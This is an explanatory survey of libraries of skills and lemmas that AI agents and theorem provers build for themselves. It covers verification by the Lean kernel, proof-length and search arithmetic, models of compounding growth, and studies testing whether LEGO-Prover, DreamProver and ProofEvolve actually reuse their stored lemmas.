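# Libraries of skills and lemmas that AI systems build for themselves: self-improvement and oversight

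## What is a self-built library, and how could it make an AI system more capable?

A self-built library is a lasting collection of items that an AI system has made and found to work, and that it can search and reuse on later tasks. An item may be a short program, a set of written instructions or a mathematical lemma. The language model that writes and uses the items is called the base model. In many of these systems the base model is frozen, meaning that its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds, don't change. Any capability such a system gains over time comes from its library.

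Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks*, built a library of this kind for an agent, a language model that acts step by step, here by clicking and typing in a web browser. In one example, the agent had to find out how many of an online shop's reviews mention the word "satisfied". It clicked "Marketing", then "All Reviews", typed the word into a search box, clicked "Search" and reported the answer, 2. There was no answer key, so the same language model, given a separate prompt, judged whether the attempt had succeeded.

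The model then rewrote the successful attempt as two short Python functions. One, `open_marketing_reviews()`, makes the two menu clicks. The other, `search_reviews()`, takes a search term, types it in and starts the search.

Before storing the functions, the system tested them by replaying the task with function calls in place of the individual clicks. It left out the last step, the message "2", because including it would have ended the replay on the right answer even if both functions did nothing. The agent had to finish the task itself from wherever the functions had brought it. The system added the functions to the library only if the model judged the finished task correct, the replay had called at least one new function, and every such call had changed something in the browser.

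On a later task, the agent can call `search_reviews()` as well as click and type. If the new question is about reviews that mention "broken", one call replaces two steps. The other function is less useful elsewhere because it has the names of this site's menu links written into it.

### Why this counts as learning

Write L(t) for the library before the review task and L(t+1) for the library afterwards. In the example,

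L(t+1) = L(t) ∪ {`open_marketing_reviews`, `search_reviews`}.

*Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of 124 papers on such systems, gives a general form for these updates. The new library, L(t+1), is a function of the current library, L(t), an event that triggers the update (a finished task, a failure, a timer), and a signal about what went well or badly. The system may add an item, rewrite one, merge two, split one or delete one.

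An agent's behaviour on a task depends on its base model and on the stored items that the model sees, so changing the library changes the behaviour even when the model is fixed. *Selm* (2026), which describes one such system, uses the notation r(L, x) for the score of library L on task x with the model frozen. The system searches for a library that raises this score, much as ordinary training searches for weights that raise a score.

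People deploy the model and its library together, and the combination acts differently on later tasks because of what happened on earlier ones, which is what "learning" usually means. Li therefore treats the step from L(t) to L(t+1) as a learning rule. The base model itself learns nothing, and deleting the library puts it back where it started. Consulting a fixed handbook does not count as learning, because it changes the model's input but not the handbook.

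A self-built library could let an agent do more with a limited number of steps and a model that can take in only a limited amount of text at once. *SoK*, a review of agent skills (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a coding agent that has fixed the same kind of bug a hundred times and still works out the hundred-and-first fix from scratch. With a stored procedure, the agent doesn't have to work out the fix again, so it can use the steps it saves on a longer task. New procedures can also call old ones.

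### Skills, verifiers, admission and retrieval

A skill is a stored procedure for an agent. Jiang and colleagues define it by four parts: a condition for when it applies, the procedure itself, a condition for when it is finished, and an interface through which an agent or another skill can call it. For `search_reviews()`, the first part is roughly "a page of reviews is open and the task needs some of them", and the interface is the function's name and arguments. A memory of past events, by contrast, records what happened but doesn't specify how to act. By Li's definition, the same Python function is an ordinary software tool if people supply and maintain it, and a skill if the agent proposed it, checked it and keeps revising it.

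The verifier decides whether an item works, and may be a test suite, a proof checker or a model acting as judge. Admission is the decision to let a new item into the library. A system can admit an item in stages, keeping it on trial or in quarantine until more evidence arrives. The loop depends most on admission because language models easily produce plausible candidates, and without a filter the library would contain everything the model ever tried.

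Retrieval means choosing which stored items to show the model for a given task. Wang and colleagues' agent hardly needed it, because its library was small enough to show in full. A large library needs a search step, and a good item doesn't help if the search misses it.

### The same loop with a lemma

In mathematics the stored item is usually a lemma, a proven statement used as a step in proving others. In *DreamProver*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a theorem-proving agent that follows the same cycle. It works through practice theorems, collects the intermediate statements that come up, and has a language model propose more general lemmas that would cover groups of them. The agent keeps a proposed lemma only if it can prove it.

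One lemma in its library is Dirichlet's theorem on arithmetic progressions. If a and n have no common factor, then by this theorem infinitely many primes leave the same remainder as a when divided by n. A later problem was to prove that infinitely many primes end in 9. With the lemma, the system only had to check that 9 and 10 have no common factor and then apply the lemma with a = 9 and n = 10. Without it, the system would have needed a separate argument for this case.

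The example also shows why retrieval is hard. The phrase "ends in the digit 9" doesn't mention Dirichlet, so a person or program has to notice that the last digit is a remainder on division by 10. *LeanSearch v2* (2026) is about finding lemmas in Mathlib, the large human-reviewed mathematics library for the proof assistant Lean. It describes recognizing such connections as the main difficulty, which Mathlib's size of over a hundred thousand entries makes worse. A prover that cannot find the right lemma keeps re-proving results that the library already holds.

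### What Lean does when it accepts a proof

A proof assistant such as Lean is software in which people or programs write definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step. Putting mathematics into this form is called formalization.

Every expression in Lean has a type. For example, the number 3 has the type "natural number". Statements are also types, and a proof of a statement is an expression whose type is that statement. To check a proof, Lean works out the proof's type and compares it with the statement the author wrote. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives a very small example. Suppose h is a proof that a = b, and the theorem to prove is b = a. The expression `h.symm` reverses the equation, so its type is b = a, and Lean accepts it as a proof of the theorem.

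For anything longer, authors mostly write tactics. These are commands that search for the proof expression and assemble it, and they can be large and complicated programs. The verdict belongs to a much smaller program, the kernel. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to the kernel, lists its steps for a theorem:

1. Check that the name is new, and that the statement is well formed and has no loose variables.
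2. Work out the type of the proof expression.
3. Accept only if that type and the statement are equal by definition, roughly meaning that they come out the same once one unfolds the definitions and carries out the computations.

Lean adds a theorem to its environment, the list of everything accepted so far, only after the kernel accepts it. Later proofs can then cite the theorem by name, so Lean has a small L(t) to L(t+1) loop.

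The kernel only checks proofs. According to the Lean reference manual, a bug in a tactic does not threaten soundness, because every tactic must produce a complete proof expression for the kernel to check. This makes the arrangement attractive for AI, since it doesn't matter if a model guesses, searches blindly or misunderstands the problem, as long as its final expression passes. The kernel is also small enough that outsiders can write their own version and recheck the same proofs.

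If the kernel accepts a proof, the statement follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant.

### Forms of stored item, and how strong a check each allows

| Form | Strongest usual check | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Lemma with a formal proof | The kernel of a proof assistant | The formal statement holds in every case it covers, given its axioms and definitions |
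| Code | Running it, on tests or on a real task | It worked in the cases tried |
| Package of instructions and code | Tests for the code, judgement for the text | The code worked in the cases tried, and the text looked sound |
| Written instructions | A judge's opinion, or success on later tasks | The text looked sound, or tasks went well with it in use |

The first row differs greatly from the rest because a proof covers infinitely many cases at once. Tests cover only the cases somebody thought to run, which is why Li describes execution checks as precise but narrow. A model acting as judge can assess more, including whether an instruction makes sense, but its standards may drift, and a candidate can satisfy its criteria without being any good.

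Even the row for code describes some systems too favorably. In the review example, the replay showed that the functions ran and changed something in the browser, but a language model still had to judge whether the task was done correctly.

Packages have become a common format for agent skills. According to *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026), a package usually contains a main text file, often named SKILL.md, and optional scripts, reference documents and settings. The main file includes the workflow and a description used to retrieve the skill. In many systems, the agent first sees only this short description, opens the full instructions if the skill looks relevant, and runs the code if the instructions call for it. Checking only the scripts would therefore miss the written instructions that also guide the agent.

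Some systems store what they learn in two forms. *CircuitProver* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to prove that computer circuits do what their designers intended. One circuit in the study adds two binary numbers block by block, with each block passing a carry to the next. The system stored a theorem and a note from that one proof. The theorem states that, for any width, if every block gets its own sum and carry right, the whole circuit does too. The system first removed everything specific to the original circuit, such as its signal names, so that the theorem would apply to others. The note describes the pattern in a circuit's code that should prompt the system to use the theorem, and explains how to apply it. Another adder built from blocks then needs a new proof only for the behaviour of a single block.

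The kernel checks only the theorem, so the note goes unchecked. This is tolerable here because a bad note can waste the system's time but cannot get a false theorem past the kernel. A web agent has no such later check. If a stored instruction leads it to press the wrong button, that click can immediately place an order or delete a file. A weak check on a stored item therefore matters more when there is no strong check later, at the point where the agent's work takes effect.

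A borderline case is distillation, in which a system trains its base model on library contents until a procedure stored in the library becomes part of the model's weights. The model may then no longer need the stored item, but nobody can read the procedure from the weights or delete it separately.

### Where the idea came from, and what is at issue

The idea is older than language models. Jiang and colleagues trace it to psychological models of how people store know-how and to work in reinforcement learning on reusable sequences of actions. A closer ancestor is program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs, where systems such as DreamCoder (2021) learned subroutines from the problems they solved. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) brought the idea to agents built on large language models. In its system, which plays the video game Minecraft, GPT-4 writes code for a task, such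 as making a stone shovel, and a second copy of GPT-4 judges the result. Once the second copy approves the program, the system stores it in the library under a numerical summary of its description. For each new task, the system fetches the five programs whose summaries match best. The researchers did not train GPT-4 further.

According to the paper's abstract, building skills out of other skills "compounds the agent's abilities rapidly". One of the two recurring questions below is whether this is true of Voyager or any later system. A library could save only a fixed amount of work on each task. Or each item could make the next one easier to produce, in which case a system might become much more capable without anyone retraining its model.

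The other question is how people could inspect and correct such a library. This looks easier than with a model's weights, since the items are text and people can delete them individually. But a library can grow larger than anyone has time to read. Its items also depend on one another, so deleting a bad one doesn't fix whatever the system has since built on it.

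## Why could reuse compound, and what would stop it?

Storing a lemma saves a prover from having to find and write out the same argument again. Both savings can grow when lemmas build on other lemmas. But as the library grows, the prover also has more candidates to consider at each step. These quantities are easy to count in proofs, and the same arithmetic applies to skills that call other skills.

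### Sharing: twenty lemmas or a million steps

Suppose two rules define which numbers are "reachable": 0 is reachable, and if x is reachable then so is x + 1. The obvious proof that 1,048,576, or 2^20, is reachable applies the second rule 1,048,576 times.

A much shorter proof uses lemmas about jumps. Let J(k) be the statement that if any number y is reachable, then y + 2^k is too. J(0) is the second rule. J(1) follows from using J(0) twice, J(2) from using J(1) twice, and so on for twenty lemmas, up to J(20). Applying J(20) to 0 gives the result. Without stored lemmas, the prover would have to write out the proof of J(19) twice, each time with two copies of the proof of J(18) inside it, and would end up with about a million copies of the base step.

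Logicians call this use of a lemma a cut. One part of a proof establishes a statement A, another part uses A as an assumption to reach a conclusion, and the cut joins the two. In 1935 Gerhard Gentzen proved that cuts are never necessary in first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not", "for all" and "there exists". The procedure for removing them, called cut elimination, works roughly by replacing each use of A with a copy of A's proof. So in first-order logic, a library of lemmas changes only how long proofs are, not which theorems are provable in principle.

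Removing lemmas can lengthen a proof far more than in the example. Around 1980, Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov independently found theorems for which removing the lemmas lengthens the proof by more than any fixed tower of exponentials (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on). Buss (2012), in *Sharpened Lower Bounds for Cut Elimination*, proves a version of this result with the same jumping trick. J(0) holds, and whenever J(k) holds, J(k+1) does too. These two facts have the same form as the two rules for numbers, so the same kind of jump works on the J statements. About twenty more lemmas prove J(1,048,576), and therefore that 2^1,048,576, a number with more than 300,000 digits, is reachable. Each further layer of lemmas about lemmas adds another exponential to the tower.

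Buss also shows that a lemma-free proof must include a separate step for every number below the target. Such a proof can only apply the rule "from x to x + 1" to particular numbers. If it never applied the rule to some number n below the target, one could read "reachable" as "at most n". Everything the proof relied on would still be true, but its conclusion would be false.

In *Don't eliminate cut*, George Boolos (1984) gave an example of an inference that can be derived in a few pages by proving a handful of lemmas and then using them. Without lemmas, the derivation would be too long to write down in the physical universe, as Aryal (2026) recounts in *Studying proof data with proof theory*. Boolos concluded, in a passage that Heck (2022) quotes in *Explosion and Cut Required*, that "sustained ordinary reasoning" is impossible in systems where one cannot appeal to earlier conclusions.

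Most real proofs are far from these extremes. Aryal measured about 143,000 proofs in Mathlib. Some would be 2^300 to 2^450 times longer without their intermediate claims, but storing repeated pieces could halve the length of only 2.1% of the proofs. Of the claims that Mathlib's contributors had stated inside their proofs, 74% were used exactly once, so they helped to organize the proof but did not shorten it.

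The 2.1% figure probably understates the value of lemmas, because it counts only exact repeats and misses a general lemma that a proof applies to five different cases. Aryal also looked at the next level up, the lemmas that belong to a single project within Mathlib. Writing each of them out wherever the project uses it would roughly double the length of the median project. Even a modest factor like this compounds across layers. If a theorem rested on ten layers that each doubled the length, the full proof would be about a thousand times longer.

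*Lemmas* (Rawson, Wernhard and colleagues, 2023) gives an example between the toy case and the typical one. In the problems it studies, the only rule of inference is to conclude y from "x implies y" and x. One of these problems had been extremely hard for automated provers for decades. The paper's system found a proof of it with 46 distinct steps. The same proof has 3,276 steps when every repeated step is written out each time it is used.

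### Search: adding costs instead of multiplying them

Finding a proof is usually harder than writing it down. Suppose a prover has 10 possible moves at each step and the proof is 12 steps long. A blind search may have to try 10^12 paths. Now suppose the prover already has three intermediate statements that the proof passes through, one after every third step. It can search for each 3-step piece separately, with at most 1,000 tries per piece and 4,000 in total. At a million tries per second, the search takes at most four milliseconds instead of up to eleven and a half days.

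The calculation assumes that the prover already has the right pieces. If it had 630 candidates for each of the three intermediate statements and tried every combination from scratch, it would face about 250 million combinations at 4,000 tries each, which is again 10^12 tries. A better prover would record which pieces it had already tried, but there are also far more than 630 possible statements.

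A later example from Boolos, the "curious inference", shows how much can depend on one particular idea. It concerns a function that grows so fast that no first-order proof would fit in the universe, even with lemmas. Boolos found a short proof by moving to a richer logic, in which definitions can refer to all properties of numbers at once. In *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022) tried the problem on automated provers for this richer logic. They had to supply some shorthand definitions by hand, but the provers then found the lemmas and the short proof on their own. According to *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026), the definition of an "inductive" property is enough by itself, and the provers then finish in milliseconds. A library would have made the problem easy if it included that definition, but otherwise might not have helped at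 all, even with a thousand others.

When a system stores the right pieces, the reduction in search can compound. For example, suppose a prover gets 1,000 tries per problem, enough to find any 3-step proof. In the first round, it proves and stores lemmas with 3-step proofs. If it can use each lemma as a single step, the same 1,000 tries in the second round will find proofs that would have taken 9 of the original steps. The third round reaches proofs of 27 original steps and the sixth reaches 729, with no increase in computing power.

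This works only if the prover still has no more than 10 choices at each step, so the new lemmas would have to replace old moves. Systems usually add them to the existing moves instead.

### Dilution: when more lemmas make search slower

Suppose a library cuts a proof from 6 steps to 3 but adds r candidates to each step. Without the library, the prover needs up to 10^6 tries. With it, the prover needs up to (10 + r)^3. The library pays only while

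(10 + r)^3 < 10^6,

which means that r must stay below 90. With 40 extra candidates the search is eight times cheaper than before. With 190 it is eight times more expensive.

More generally, if a library shortens a proof from n steps to m, and the prover started with b choices per step, the library reduces the search only if r, the number of candidates it adds to each step, stays below b^(n/m) − b. With b = 10, a library that cuts the proof from 6 steps to 5 can add at most 5 candidates, while one that cuts it from 6 to 2 can add 989. Lemmas that replace many steps are therefore worth having even in a crowded library, but those that save only an occasional step mostly aren't.

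Here r is the number of extra candidates the prover considers at each step, which can be much smaller than the number of items in the library. Good retrieval keeps r low, but retrieval can also miss the item the prover needs. If the system shows the prover 20 stored lemmas at each step, the search takes at most 27,000 tries, a 37-fold reduction. But if each of the three lemmas needed has an independent 80% chance of being shown, all three will appear only about half the time. When they don't, the prover has to fall back on the million-try search. This raises the average to about 515,000 tries, which wipes out most of the 37-fold reduction.

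Real provers do better than blind search because they try promising candidates first. Rawson and colleagues tested how many extra lemmas two such provers could handle on 312 problems, with 100 seconds per problem. The provers were Vampire, one of the leading provers for first-order logic, and SGCD, a specialized prover which they also used to generate the lemmas.

| Lemmas supplied per problem | Problems solved by Vampire | Problems solved by SGCD |
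|---|---|---|
| 0 | 227 | 275 |
| 10 | 226 | 278 |
| 25 | 242 | 285 |
| 50 | 246 | 284 |
| 100 | 258 | 281 |
| 200 | 257 | 283 |
| 500 | 258 | 284 |

Twenty-five lemmas were enough to help both provers, and 500 did no harm. But the gains stopped at about 100 lemmas for Vampire and 25 for SGCD. For each problem, SGCD generated a large set of candidates, and a model trained on earlier proofs picked the ones most likely to help. So the table shows that provers can handle a few hundred well-chosen lemmas, but not how they would perform with arbitrary ones.

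Results for other provers varied. leanCoP, which cannot reuse its own intermediate results, went from solving 77 problems to 113 with a 30-minute limit. E, a strong prover that generates lemmas as it goes, went from 281 to 275 with the same limit, although it solved some problems it had previously missed. For the 46-step proof, the researchers generated 98,198 lemmas and supplied the 2,900 that ranked highest on a few simple features. The final proof used 12 of them. The method worked only when the number of lemmas supplied fell within certain ranges around 3,000, and the researchers could not explain why.

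DreamProver, the system by Zhang and colleagues that learned Dirichlet's theorem, avoids the problem by keeping its library small. Once the library is full, it drops the lemmas it has used least. This kept the total below 100, few enough to give the language model all of them at once. Skill libraries can become crowded in the same way, especially when many descriptions are similar.

### Which items are worth keeping

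If every extra item has a downside, a system needs a rule for what to store. DreamCoder, the program-writing system from 2021, uses compression. It adds the length of the library to the length of all its past solutions, rewritten to use the library wherever possible, and keeps the abstractions that make this total shortest.

Aryal gives a simple version of the same rule for lemmas inside a proof. If a piece is p steps long and the proof uses it u times, naming it pays when

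(u − 1) × p > u + 1.

The inequality compares the length of u full copies of the piece with the length of one copy, plus one step for each use and one for the name. A 5-step piece that comes up 20 times takes 100 steps written out and 26 as a lemma. Naming a piece that comes up twice saves steps only if the piece is at least 4 steps long, and naming a piece that comes up once never saves any.

DreamCoder's version also takes dilution into account, because it measures length in bits. Picking one item out of 10 takes about 3.3 bits, and picking one out of 100 takes about 6.6. Six picks from 10 items therefore take as many bits as three picks from 100, about 20. This is the same break-even point as r = 90. The real system gives common items shorter codes, so an extra item's effect on length depends on how often the system uses it. DreamCoder also tries programs with short descriptions earlier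 in its search, so a library that shortens the descriptions of old solutions should help it find similar new ones sooner.

*Automated Discovery of Tactic Libraries for Interactive Theorem Proving* (Xin, Xin and colleagues, 2025) applies the compression rule to tactics, the commands people use to build proofs. Its tool, TacMiner, searches a collection of proofs in the proof assistant Rocq for recurring combinations of commands. It compares how the commands depend on each other, so it can recognize a pattern even when the commands are written in a different order. Short patterns tend to appear in more places but save less each time, so TacMiner picks the pattern that shortens the whole collection most. It then rewrites the proofs to use that pattern and searches for the next one.

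The new tactics made the proofs 26% shorter on average. More importantly, an existing automated prover proved 172% more theorems when given the tactics, which suggests that what shortens old proofs can also help find new ones. But this result comes from a set of only 50 proofs, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary.

*Algorithmic Introduction of Quantified Cuts* (Hetzl, Leitsch and colleagues, 2014) describes an algorithm that reverses cut elimination, the procedure that removes lemmas from a proof. The algorithm finds regularities in a proof without lemmas and works out lemmas that would account for them, which can make the proof exponentially shorter. An AI system that builds its own library could use a method like this to shorten its proofs after finding them and identify lemmas worth storing.

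Compression is measured only on past solutions, though, so the rule would discard a lemma that came up once in a hundred easy problems even if the next hard problem depended on it. It could easily miss something like the single definition that makes a short proof of Boolos's curious inference possible. Mathematicians also seem to keep many lemmas for reasons other than shortening proofs, since 74% of the claims were used only once.

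A system can instead measure directly how much an item helps with search, which is what the library is supposed to improve. Rawson and colleagues took problems that a prover had already solved, added a lemma, ran the prover again, and recorded how much less work it needed. Training their lemma selector on this measure worked better than training it on how much each lemma shortened the proof. Measuring this way takes more computing, because the system has to attempt every problem again for every lemma.

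### What compounding would look like

A simple equation makes it possible to say what "compounding" means:

dL/dt = aL^k.

L is the number of useful items in the library, and dL/dt is the rate at which the system adds more. The constant a depends on the base model, the computing power and the difficulty of the tasks. The exponent k measures how strongly existing items speed up the production of new ones.

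If k is 0, the library doesn't help and the system adds items at a constant rate. If k is between 0 and 1, the system speeds up, but each doubling of the library takes longer than the last. At k = 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. Above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the library size in the equation becomes infinite at a finite date. k is negative if dilution is so bad that each new item makes the next harder to produce.

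The table compares four libraries that each start with 100 items and initially grow by 10 items a day.

| k | Days from 100 to 200 items | From 200 to 400 | From 400 to 800 | Total days from 100 to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 990 |
| 0.5 | 8.3 | 11.7 | 16.6 | 180 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 46 |
| 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 9.9 |

The first doubling takes between 5 and 10 days in all four cases, so a short trial would barely tell them apart. The differences become very large later, and with k = 2 the equation gives an infinite library on day 10. No real system would reach that point, because something else, such as the time needed to check each item, would limit the rate first. k is also unlikely to stay constant. It could be high at first, while the system is collecting pieces that almost every task needs, and fall as those run out and the library gets more crowded.

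To estimate k, one compares the rate of new items at two library sizes:

k = log(rate₂ / rate₁) / log(L₂ / L₁).

If a system adds 10 useful items a day when it has 100, and 20 a day when it has 400, then k = log 2 / log 4 = 0.5. If it instead adds 40 a day when it has 400, k is 1.

A graph of library size over time isn't enough to show whether reuse compounds. If the operators double the number of machines every month, the library can grow exponentially even though k is 0. A better base model or an easier batch of tasks would have a similar effect. A fair experiment would freeze one model, save its library at several sizes, say 100, 200 and 400 items, and give the model the same new tasks and the same amount of computing with each version. Researchers should count only new items that prove useful on later tasks. Otherwise a system that stored fifty variants of one lemma would appear to be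 speeding up.

In a small experiment, Rawson and colleagues let provers learn from their own successful proofs which lemmas to use, then repeated the process. With a limit of 50 seconds per problem, the prover SGCD initially solved 266 of 312 problems, then 280 after the first round and 281 after the second. A simpler prover with a 30-minute limit went from 105 to 130 and then to 128. SGCD had few problems left to solve, but the simpler prover had more than half left, so a lack of problems can't explain why it stopped improving. This is only weak evidence about k, because the remaining problems were probably harder and the system generated a fresh set of lemmas for each problem instead of building up one library.

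## Do AI theorem provers benefit from their own stored lemmas?

Some systems keep a single library and add to it as they go, unlike the provers in Rawson and colleagues' experiment, so they give more direct evidence about reuse. The developers of LEGO-Prover, an early example, reported a clear benefit, but other researchers then found that it almost never used a lemma twice. Newer systems do gain from their stored lemmas on some kinds of problem, though their results do not yet show that the gains compound.

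### LEGO-Prover and its 22,532 lemmas

In *LEGO-Prover*, Wang, Xin and colleagues (2024) used ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) to write proofs for Isabelle, a proof assistant similar to Lean. They tested the system on miniF2F, a set of 488 problems ranging from school algebra to the International Mathematical Olympiad. In the main experiment, each problem came with a human-written proof in ordinary language, so the system mostly had to turn that proof into a formal one.

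Two programs ran side by side and shared a library. One, the prover, broke the informal proof into small steps and listed lemmas that might help. It then searched the library for similar lemmas and wrote a formal proof with the results as input. If Isabelle accepted a lemma in that proof, it went into the library. If not, its statement went onto a list of requests.

The second program, the evolver, tried to prove the requests. It also rewrote stored lemmas into more general forms, for example by replacing a particular number with a variable. A new lemma had to pass Isabelle's check and differ enough from those already stored.

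The library grew to 22,532 lemmas, about nine tenths of them from the evolver. After 100 attempts per problem, the system had solved 135 of 244 problems (55.3%) with the library and 123 (50.4%) without it. This gap of 4.9 percentage points was up from 3.3 after 50 attempts. Wang and colleagues took the widening gap as support for their idea that the prover improves as the library grows.

But the run without a library also had no evolver, so it used far less computation. The evolver may have helped simply by working longer on the hard steps of each problem. One of the paper's examples is to prove that 2 − √2 ≥ 2 − x − 1/(2x) for every positive x. The stored lemma that helped was x + 1/(2x) ≥ √2, the same inequality rearranged. This lemma would rarely be useful for another problem.

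### How often did the prover use a lemma twice?

Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, examined the logs that LEGO-Prover's developers had released. They counted a lemma as reused only if it appeared in the proofs of at least two problems. Of more than 20,000 lemmas, 1,233 were given to the prover in a successful attempt. One of these appeared word for word in two proofs, and none appeared in three. The model might have edited a lemma but kept its name, so the researchers also searched for names. They found six lemmas whose names appeared in two proofs, and none whose names appeared in three.

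In a larger follow-up, *Is This LLM Library Learning?*, Berlot-Attwell, Sesterhenn and colleagues (2026) ran LEGO-Prover with five other language models. The prover was given 1,583 stored lemmas in its successful attempts. It used 346 of them by name in at least one proof, but only 4 in more than one.

The prover could also have borrowed from a lemma without copying it. To check, the researchers measured how much of a lemma's text reappeared in a proof in the same order, allowing for other text in between. When they set the bar high enough that no two solved problems shared a lemma, 30–40% of the solved problems still drew on one. So the prover did use its lemmas, but each was useful for a single problem. One proof, for example, reproduced this stored formula almost exactly:

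(2 + 3)(2² + 3²)(2⁴ + 3⁴) ⋯ = 3^(2^n) − 2^(2^n), with n factors on the left.

The formula is correct and holds for every n, but very few other problems involve this product.

### Comparing systems at equal cost

If LEGO-Prover hardly reused its lemmas, its higher score needs another explanation, and Berlot-Attwell and colleagues proposed extra computing. They compared LEGO-Prover with Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler method that also turns informal proofs into formal ones but has no library. Each LEGO-Prover attempt used 6 to 14 times as much computing. The table gives the share of problems each solved, first with the same number of attempts and then with LEGO-Prover limited to roughly the same amount of computing.

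| Base model | Draft-Sketch-Prove | LEGO-Prover, same number of attempts | LEGO-Prover, similar cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| o3-mini | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.8% | 30.6% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.2% | 29.0% | 15.7% |

With the same number of attempts, LEGO-Prover did better with four of the five models, but at similar cost it was clearly ahead only with Llama 3.1. The results for o3-mini and Qwen3-14B are rough because the researchers could afford to test them on only a tenth of the problems, about 24 for each model.

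Cutting LEGO-Prover's attempts might also be unfair, since a library needs time to fill up, so the researchers then gave Draft-Sketch-Prove more attempts. With these, Draft-Sketch-Prove generally matched or beat LEGO-Prover, again except with Llama 3.1, where the extra attempts still closed more than half of the gap.

They ran one more test to see whether shared lemmas explained the rest of the gap with Llama 3.1. They gave each problem its own library, so no lemma could pass from one problem to another, and left the evolver unchanged. The system solved 30.9% of the problems with separate libraries and 29.0% with a shared one. Its advantage must therefore have come from repeated work on the same problem.

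The same study covered two systems that solve math problems by writing Python and store functions instead of lemmas. The first, TroVE, writes 15 solutions to each problem and takes a majority vote. Five don't use the library, five do, and five create new functions. TroVE's developers had compared it with a plain model that got only five tries. When Berlot-Attwell and colleagues gave the plain model 15 tries, it scored higher than TroVE in 15 of 20 comparisons, though sometimes by very little. TroVE's stored functions were mostly trivial and sometimes wrong, such as `is_cube(x)`, which checked whether x³ equals x.

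The second system, AgentOptimizer, did reuse its functions but gained nothing from them. With GPT-4o, it solved 64.2% of a set of geometry problems for $11.22, while the same model with an ordinary Python tool solved 66.3% for $1.28. Reuse alone therefore does not show a benefit, since a model may call a stored function that it could have written just as easily.

These studies are strong evidence against the explanation that LEGO-Prover's developers gave for its gains. They are weaker evidence about libraries in general, as Berlot-Attwell and colleagues acknowledge. The problem sets may have offered few chances for reuse, and the models were weak by late-2026 standards. A stronger model might write more widely useful lemmas.

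### DreamProver: fewer and more general lemmas

DreamProver, the system that learned Dirichlet's theorem, tries to avoid single-use lemmas. One of its two supervising authors, Xujie Si, also co-wrote both of the critical studies. For each area of mathematics, Zhang and colleagues gave the system about 100 practice theorems and an empty library. It then went through five rounds of the following cycle:

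1. **Proving.** The system tries to prove each practice theorem with the lemmas it has. If it fails, it splits the theorem into smaller statements and checks that they add up to a proof of the original.
2. **Abstracting.** A language model describes each of these statements in words, and the system groups those with similar descriptions. The model then proposes general lemmas for each group. The system discards a proposal whose logical form doesn't resemble any statement in the group.
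3. **Pruning.** The system removes near-duplicates, lemmas it cannot prove and, once the library is full, those it has used least.

The researchers then tested the finished library on other problems. They also tried several simpler versions on the same 154 inequality problems, with GPT-5.3-Codex as the base model.

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Full system, five rounds | 104 |
| One round | 76 |
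| One round, without grouping similar statements | 53 |
| Search in a library like LEGO-Prover's | 61 |
| No library | 55 |

The full library nearly doubled the number of problems solved. The LEGO-Prover-style library raised it by only six, which fits the earlier finding that specific lemmas are rarely useful again. Without grouping, the library became so large that the system did slightly worse than with no library, which is the dilution problem from the previous section.

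DreamProver also passes the reuse test that LEGO-Prover failed. It used 35 of its 41 inequality lemmas on the test problems, 93 times in total, and they appeared in 71 of the 104 proofs. Reuse was less common in other areas. In number theory, the system used 29 of 75 lemmas, 37 times in total, so at least 21 of the 29 were used only once. A single use still counts as reuse, because the lemma came from a different set of problems. But a library seems to help much more in a field like competition inequalities, where the same few tricks recur.

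It remains partly unclear whether the library saves computing overall. DreamProver used 42–53% fewer output tokens (the units of text a model writes) than Hilbert, a prover that splits theorems in a similar way but keeps no lasting library. That figure covers the test problems but not the five rounds of practice. An equal comparison would give the version with no library extra attempts that use as much computing as those rounds. The computing used for practice could matter a great deal for 154 problems, but it would hardly matter if the library were later used on thousands.

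The rise from 76 problems with one round to 104 with five is weak evidence that the gains compound, since early lemmas may have helped the system find better ones later. However, the extra rounds also gave the system more compute and more chances to drop bad lemmas. Because the library never exceeds 100 lemmas, the experiment can't show what happens as a library keeps growing.

### ProofEvolve: saving parts of unfinished proofs

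LEGO-Prover and DreamProver both collect lemmas while they work on larger theorems. *ProofEvolve* (Ye, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more mechanical method, which turns any finished part of a proof into a lemma. For example, the proof of a theorem about a triangle with sides p, q and r might have p/q + q/p ≥ 2 as an intermediate goal.

1. **Extract.** Once Lean has accepted a complete proof of this goal, the system takes that part out. It does so even if it never manages to prove the theorem about the triangle.
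2. **Generalize.** The system lets the variables stand for any numbers and keeps only the assumptions that the proof used. The result is "for all real p and q, if p > 0 and q > 0, then p/q + q/p ≥ 2". The third side and the triangle disappear.
3. **Recheck.** Lean's kernel checks the general statement and its proof. The system stores them only if they pass.
4. **Apply.** In a later problem, the goal might be (a + 1)/b + b/(a + 1) ≥ 2. The system matches p with a + 1 and q with b. If it already knows that b > 0 but not that a + 1 > 0, the second condition becomes a new goal. The kernel checks this step too.

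With Claude Opus 4.8 as the base model, the system solved an average of 32 of 60 olympiad-level problems, compared with 14 without the fourth step. This doesn't show whether lemmas help across problems, since the system can also store a lemma while working on a problem and apply it later in the same problem. LEGO-Prover's advantage with Llama 3.1 came from that kind of repeated work on the same problem.

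Ye and colleagues separated the two effects by emptying the library before each new problem. The system solved 19.8% of theorems from artificial families with a growing library and 7.3% with an emptied one. Nothing else changed, so lemmas carried over from earlier problems must account for the difference. But the researchers had built each later theorem out of lemmas that earlier theorems established, so reuse was certain to help, which it isn't on ordinary problems.

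### A test on 744 ordinary theorems

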